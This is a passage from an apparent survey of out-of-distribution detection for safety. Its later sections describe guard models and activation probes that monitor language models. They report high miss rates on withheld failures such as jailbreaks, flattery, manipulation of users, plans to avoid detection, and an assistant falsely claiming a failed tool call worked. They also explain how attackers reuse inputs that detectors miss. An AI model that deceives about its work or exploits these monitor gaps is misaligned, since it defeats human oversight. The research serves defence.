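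The rest of the gap comes from not knowing which features matter. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the directions most useful for a particular OOD set raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average. The best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so a builder without OOD data can't choose them in advance. An extra "none of these" class has the same weakness. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as its OOD class, labelled bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice.

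Scores based on logits do not distinguish uncertainty about the label from unfamiliarity with the input. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, and the classifier's choice of label is often uncertain. Standard scores separated OOD images from these photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. This limitation matters less if the aim is to prevent errors, because an uncertain answer may deserve review even when the input is ID.

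In one of their language examples, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples in SNLI at the usual threshold. From a safety point of view, this may be the right decision, because SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels and the model may well answer correctly. Li and colleagues themselves say that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild changes to one that merely flags them.

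In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) supports the main finding but warns that mistakes in test setup can distort results. On a document benchmark, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the class labelled OOD was in its training data. Removing that class and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%. In 19 settings without this mistake, a classifier trained with OOD labels reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. The features usually contained the information needed to separate OOD from ID data, but the detectors could not find it without OOD labels.

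*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier trained on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, keeps no information about the domain, because that information doesn't help to tell the classes apart. It therefore proposes checking the domain first, in a different representation that preserves this information. Real networks probably don't discard all domain information, since detectors built on Hsu and colleagues' photograph-trained network still recognised line drawings well.

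### One rejection rule for both risks

An operator who wants to stop ID errors as well as OOD inputs has to combine two kinds of score. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out the ideal combination. *Selective classification* means letting a classifier decline ID inputs that it would probably get wrong. With OOD detection added, the aim is to minimise

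$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong, accepted}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{rejected}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted})$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD one. For a single input $x$, rejection contributes $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Acceptance contributes the probability of a wrong answer on ID data and the probability of an OOD input, each multiplied by its cost. Comparing the two and dividing by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule to reject when

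$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-\max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

For example, let $c_{\text{in}}$ be 0.1 and $c_{\text{out}}$ be 0.3:

| Input | Top class probability | $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$ | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 | Accept |
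| Ambiguous but familiar | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27 | Reject |
| Clear but strange | 0.99 | 2 | 0.006 + 0.6 = 0.61 | Reject |
| A little of both | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 | Reject |

A fixed threshold on the MSP would accept the clear but strange input. In the last row, the two risks justify rejection only when combined. If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the rule becomes a threshold on the top class probability, and if the two costs add up to 1, it depends only on the density ratio.

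The ratio requires knowledge of the OOD distribution. For builders who have only ID data, Narasimhan and colleagues replace the ratio with any existing OOD score. They prove that this adds little loss if the estimates of the class probabilities and the ratio are both accurate, but ID data can confirm only the accuracy of the class probabilities. The right penalties also depend on the share of future inputs that will be OOD. Their alternative method learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which a system already in use can collect in large numbers.

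The rule treats all ID misclassifications as equally bad. A safety monitor would usually need to weight them differently, since mistaking a tumour for harmless tissue is worse than the reverse.

### False alarms when outliers are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID data. It raises about 50,000 false alarms. If it also catches 90 of the 100 OOD inputs, only about one in 557 alarms is correct. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would spend about 835 hours finding those 90 inputs.

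Assuming that a detector catches 90% of outliers is optimistic when the outliers are difficult. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet-1K's validation set, and at the same threshold, every supervised network and detector in its comparison accepted most of them as in-distribution.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces the review workload. A detector that accepts 99.9% of a million ID inputs raises about 1,000 false alarms. If it catches only 50 of the OOD inputs at that threshold, nearly 5% of its alarms are correct, and reviewing every alarm takes under 18 hours at about one minute each. A high AUROC doesn't show that a detector performs well at such a low false-alarm rate.

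Some methods set the threshold to control the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu) treats the incoming inputs as a sequence of statistical tests and controls this rate at a chosen level. Such control is demanding when outliers are rare. In the example, with 90 correct alarms, a false discovery rate of 10% allows only 10 false ones, about one per 100,000 ID inputs. A builder who judges each input by its rank among held-out ID scores needs about 100,000 of those scores to measure a rate that low. A detector can also meet the chosen level while catching very few outliers, since even a detector that raises no alarms would meet it.

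Some alarms on ID inputs are useful because the model would have misclassified those inputs. If the classifier errs on 30% of the 50,000 flagged ID inputs, 15,000 alarms prevent an error, although an OOD benchmark counts them all as false positives. An operator should measure how many errors the alarms prevent as well as how many OOD inputs they find.

### What an alarm triggers

The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on the fallback. If one alarm in 557 prevents a harm, acting on alarms is worthwhile only when each use of the fallback does less than 1/557 of that harm. Storing an input for later inspection easily meets this condition. Emergency braking on a motorway may not, because needless braking can cause a crash. A builder can use a sensitive threshold for a mild response, such as slowing down slightly, and a stricter threshold for a drastic one.

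The fallback also has to work on the inputs that trigger it. A backup model trained on the same data may fail on the same outliers. A doctor can review an unusual scan the next day, but a remote operator may not have time to take over a car. If a sensor fails, every input may raise an alarm, leaving reviewers with more than they can check. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alarms without looking closely.

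Guérin and colleagues write that unnecessary rejections reduce a system's *availability*, its readiness to deliver a correct service. This can also affect safety. For example, a medical system that rejects half the scans from a new hospital may delay treatment there, even if most of its answers would have been right.

### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Unlike an image classifier, an object detector in a driving system draws boxes around things it recognises and treats everything else as background. If it draws no box around a mattress on the road, the mattress gets no OOD score, and the rest of the system gets no warning.

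In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) train a detector to find unknown objects as an extra class. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and got 90, from alligators to vacuum cleaners. They then used Stable Diffusion to add these objects to street photographs, either on the open road or in place of something already there. A second detector, which can look for anything described in words, checked each result and drew an accurate box around the added object. The main training set had 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial outliers.

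The tests used real road hazards. The table gives the share of unknown objects found by three detectors trained on the same ID data, with the misses and false detections of the one trained on painted outliers:

| Test set | No outliers | VOS | Painted outliers | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 83 of 557 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% | 39.8% | 57.3% | 312 of 731 | 1,222 |
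| LostAndFound | 28.7% | 17.3% | 64.6% | 683 of 1,928 | 2,565 |

The detector trained without outliers counts every box it draws as an unknown object. It finds slightly more unknown objects on RoadAnomaly but also makes 6,772 false detections. VOS does badly because its virtual outliers train the network to classify boxes but not to place them.

The simulation covered single obstacles on the road ahead, which explains the strong result on RoadObstacle. It helped much less with crowded scenes and with objects at unfamiliar viewpoints or sizes. RoadAnomaly includes flocks of sheep, while the training images contained at most three outliers each. RoadAnomaly's photographs come from the web and often don't resemble the view from a car. On this set, the ResNet-50 version had an average precision of 60.9% for large objects and 3.7% for small ones. Average precision combines finding objects with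 placing boxes accurately.

The detector generalises beyond the objects it has seen. Of the 90 kinds of object on the list, 20 also appear in the test sets, and removing them lowered the ResNet-50 version's average precision by at most 1.5 points. With another network, removing them lowered average precision on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, but removing 20 unrelated kinds lowered it by 4.1 points, so the detector also benefits from variety.

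The results depended heavily on quality control of the generated objects. When Stable Diffusion was used to replace 9,952 cars with unusual objects, it produced another car 1,307 times. Relabeling these as cars raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 46.9% with accurate boxes for the generated objects and 1.3% without them.

Half of the detections on RoadObstacle were false, and the share would probably be higher on ordinary roads, where hazards are rarer. All the painted outliers are unfamiliar objects, so the training doesn't simulate a dirty lens or a familiar lorry lying on its side. The three tests don't measure how well the detector handles those cases either.

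### Patients and scanners

Medical outliers can come from a new disease or from a change in how a hospital records its data. Karzanov and Detyniecki's virtual outliers partly addressed the first case by helping a network that grades diabetic eye disease flag other eye diseases. It is unclear from that test whether they would also help with a change of equipment.

*CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict patients' survival, examines changes in data acquisition. Scores designed for classifiers often separated ID from OOD patients poorly, and in some settings ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

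The reversal happens because large logits mean something different in a survival model than in a classifier. A classifier usually produces large logits for familiar inputs because they give strong evidence for one class. In a survival model, larger logits mean a higher predicted risk of death or another event in each period, and *CURE-OOD* found that unfamiliar data tended to raise the predicted risk. Suppose a familiar patient gets logits of −4 in each of three periods and an unfamiliar one gets −2. Their energy scores are −2.9 and −0.9, respectively, so the detector treats the unfamiliar patient as more typical.

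Reversing the score would correct this example, but a hospital would need OOD data to know that it should. The reversed detector might also tend to flag the patients who are most ill, because high predicted risk would count as a sign of unfamiliar data. Virtual outliers or held-out diseases wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem, because neither simulates a change in equipment. Holding out all the data from one scanner or hospital would be a more relevant test.

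### Safety classifiers for language models

Developers often run a separate *guard model* that reads conversations with a language model and flags unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models recognise kinds of failure absent from their training. This is difficult to test with existing guard models because their training already covers so many known failures, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 conversations. The prompts came from an existing dataset, and a language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent.

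Seven kinds of failure were withheld for testing. Four involve unusual prompts or tasks: jailbreaks, insecure code and two kinds of deception about tool use. In the other three, an ordinary prompt gets an unusual response, such as extreme flattery, an attempt to control the user or a plan to avoid detection. At a threshold that raised few false alarms on safe in-distribution conversations, the guard model caught 39% of the failures on average.

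Adding two OOD detectors raised this to 45%, a larger improvement than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of the model's internal activations, and the other measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. In one example, tool calls in the training data always succeeded. When a call failed and the assistant claimed that it had worked, the guard model classified the conversation as safe, but an OOD detector could flag the unfamiliar error message.

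The combined monitor still missed 55% of the failures. Feng and colleagues constructed many of the test conversations, so the figures don't measure the miss rate in real use. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar inputs, they included safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest adding such cases to the training data once the monitor has flagged them, so that they no longer count as OOD.

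An *activation probe* is a cheaper monitor, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the deployed language model. According to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the training data for these probes are almost always synthetic. When the paper cut the number of training examples from 590 to 80, using prompts that described the expected conversations in detail, the AUROC fell by only a few points for probes that detect harmful or high-stakes content, but by up to 21 points for a third kind, instruction probes. With 80 real examples from the test distributions, the losses were 2, 6 and 18 points for harmful, high-stakes and instruction probes respectively. Real data had nearly the same limitation as synthetic data, which supports the paper's claim that what matters is coverage of the expected inputs, and someone who can't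 describe those inputs can't ensure that they are covered.

Probes also become less reliable when the form of the input changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved safety probes between related datasets and found that they did not always perform reliably. Real conversations lay further from the probes' reference examples than the curated prompts used to build them, which again suggests a coverage problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are also difficult for the language models themselves.

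*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that a few examples of a rare failure can be enough if the builder also has many ordinary examples. But one of its tasks was spam detection, which is easy for current models, and people who read the additional spam written by a language model found some examples very similar to one another. The paper adds that if the only examples of a system's misalignment came from the system itself, their quality and variety would be hard to check.

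### When someone chooses the inputs

A miss rate is an average over a distribution of outliers. If the detector accepts 1% of simulated harmful inputs, and real ones follow the same distribution, about 1% of the real ones will get through. But an attacker doesn't draw inputs from a fixed distribution. An attacker who finds one harmful input that the detector accepts can keep reusing it, and the miss rate for that attacker is then 100%.

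An ordinary test fixes the outlier distribution $D_{\text{out}}$ and then measures the detector $h$. An attacker sees how $h$ behaves and chooses $D_{\text{out}}$ in response. The statistical bound from a test without an attacker therefore no longer applies, even if the simulator was accurate before deployment. Drawing more simulated outliers makes the average more precise, but $D_{\text{out}}$ still depends on $h$. An update to the detector may block the old inputs and lead attackers to new ones. Feng and colleagues note that defences against one jailbreak often fail against others.

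A tester can partly prepare for attacks by searching for the worst inputs instead of sampling typical ones, and by repeating the search after every update. An operator can also limit repeated attempts and monitor a user's behaviour over time, since a series of near misses is more suspicious than a single strange input. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't guarantee that the detector will miss attacks no more often than its average miss rate.

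An OOD detector can still restrict the attacker's choices. A harmful input has to resemble ordinary ones to avoid detection, and a classifier trained on known harms is more likely to recognise harm in a familiar form. The benefit disappears if the attacker can find inputs that neither the detector nor the classifier flags.

### Regulation and the case for several layers

An OOD detector could help a high-risk AI system meet Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), although the Act doesn't prescribe one. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them can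 notice anomalies and unexpected performance and stop the system safely. Neither article sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate, so the developer has to choose these and justify them for the particular use.

An OOD detector would be hard to justify as the only protection, given the miss rates in the driving and language-model experiments, but it can still be worth adding to other safeguards. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the guard model missed 61 of every 100 failures, and the two OOD detectors caught a net six of these without using any unsafe examples. Both figures are for a low false-alarm rate on safe ID conversations, so the gain didn't come merely from flagging more safe conversations.

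A safety layer adds more protection when it fails on different inputs from the other layers. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful inputs will together miss 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same inputs. An OOD score computed from a classifier's own features is likely to share some of the classifier's failures. For example, if the classifier computes similar features for an airplane and a dog, it may label the airplane a dog, and the score may not flag the error. A different sensor, a separately trained network or a fixed limit on what the system may do is more likely to fail independently.

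Each layer also adds false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 5% of ID inputs can together flag up to 10%, so the builder may have to make both less sensitive to keep the total false alarm rate acceptable. Before adding a layer, the builder can test the combination on held-out failures and count the harmful errors that only the new layer catches.
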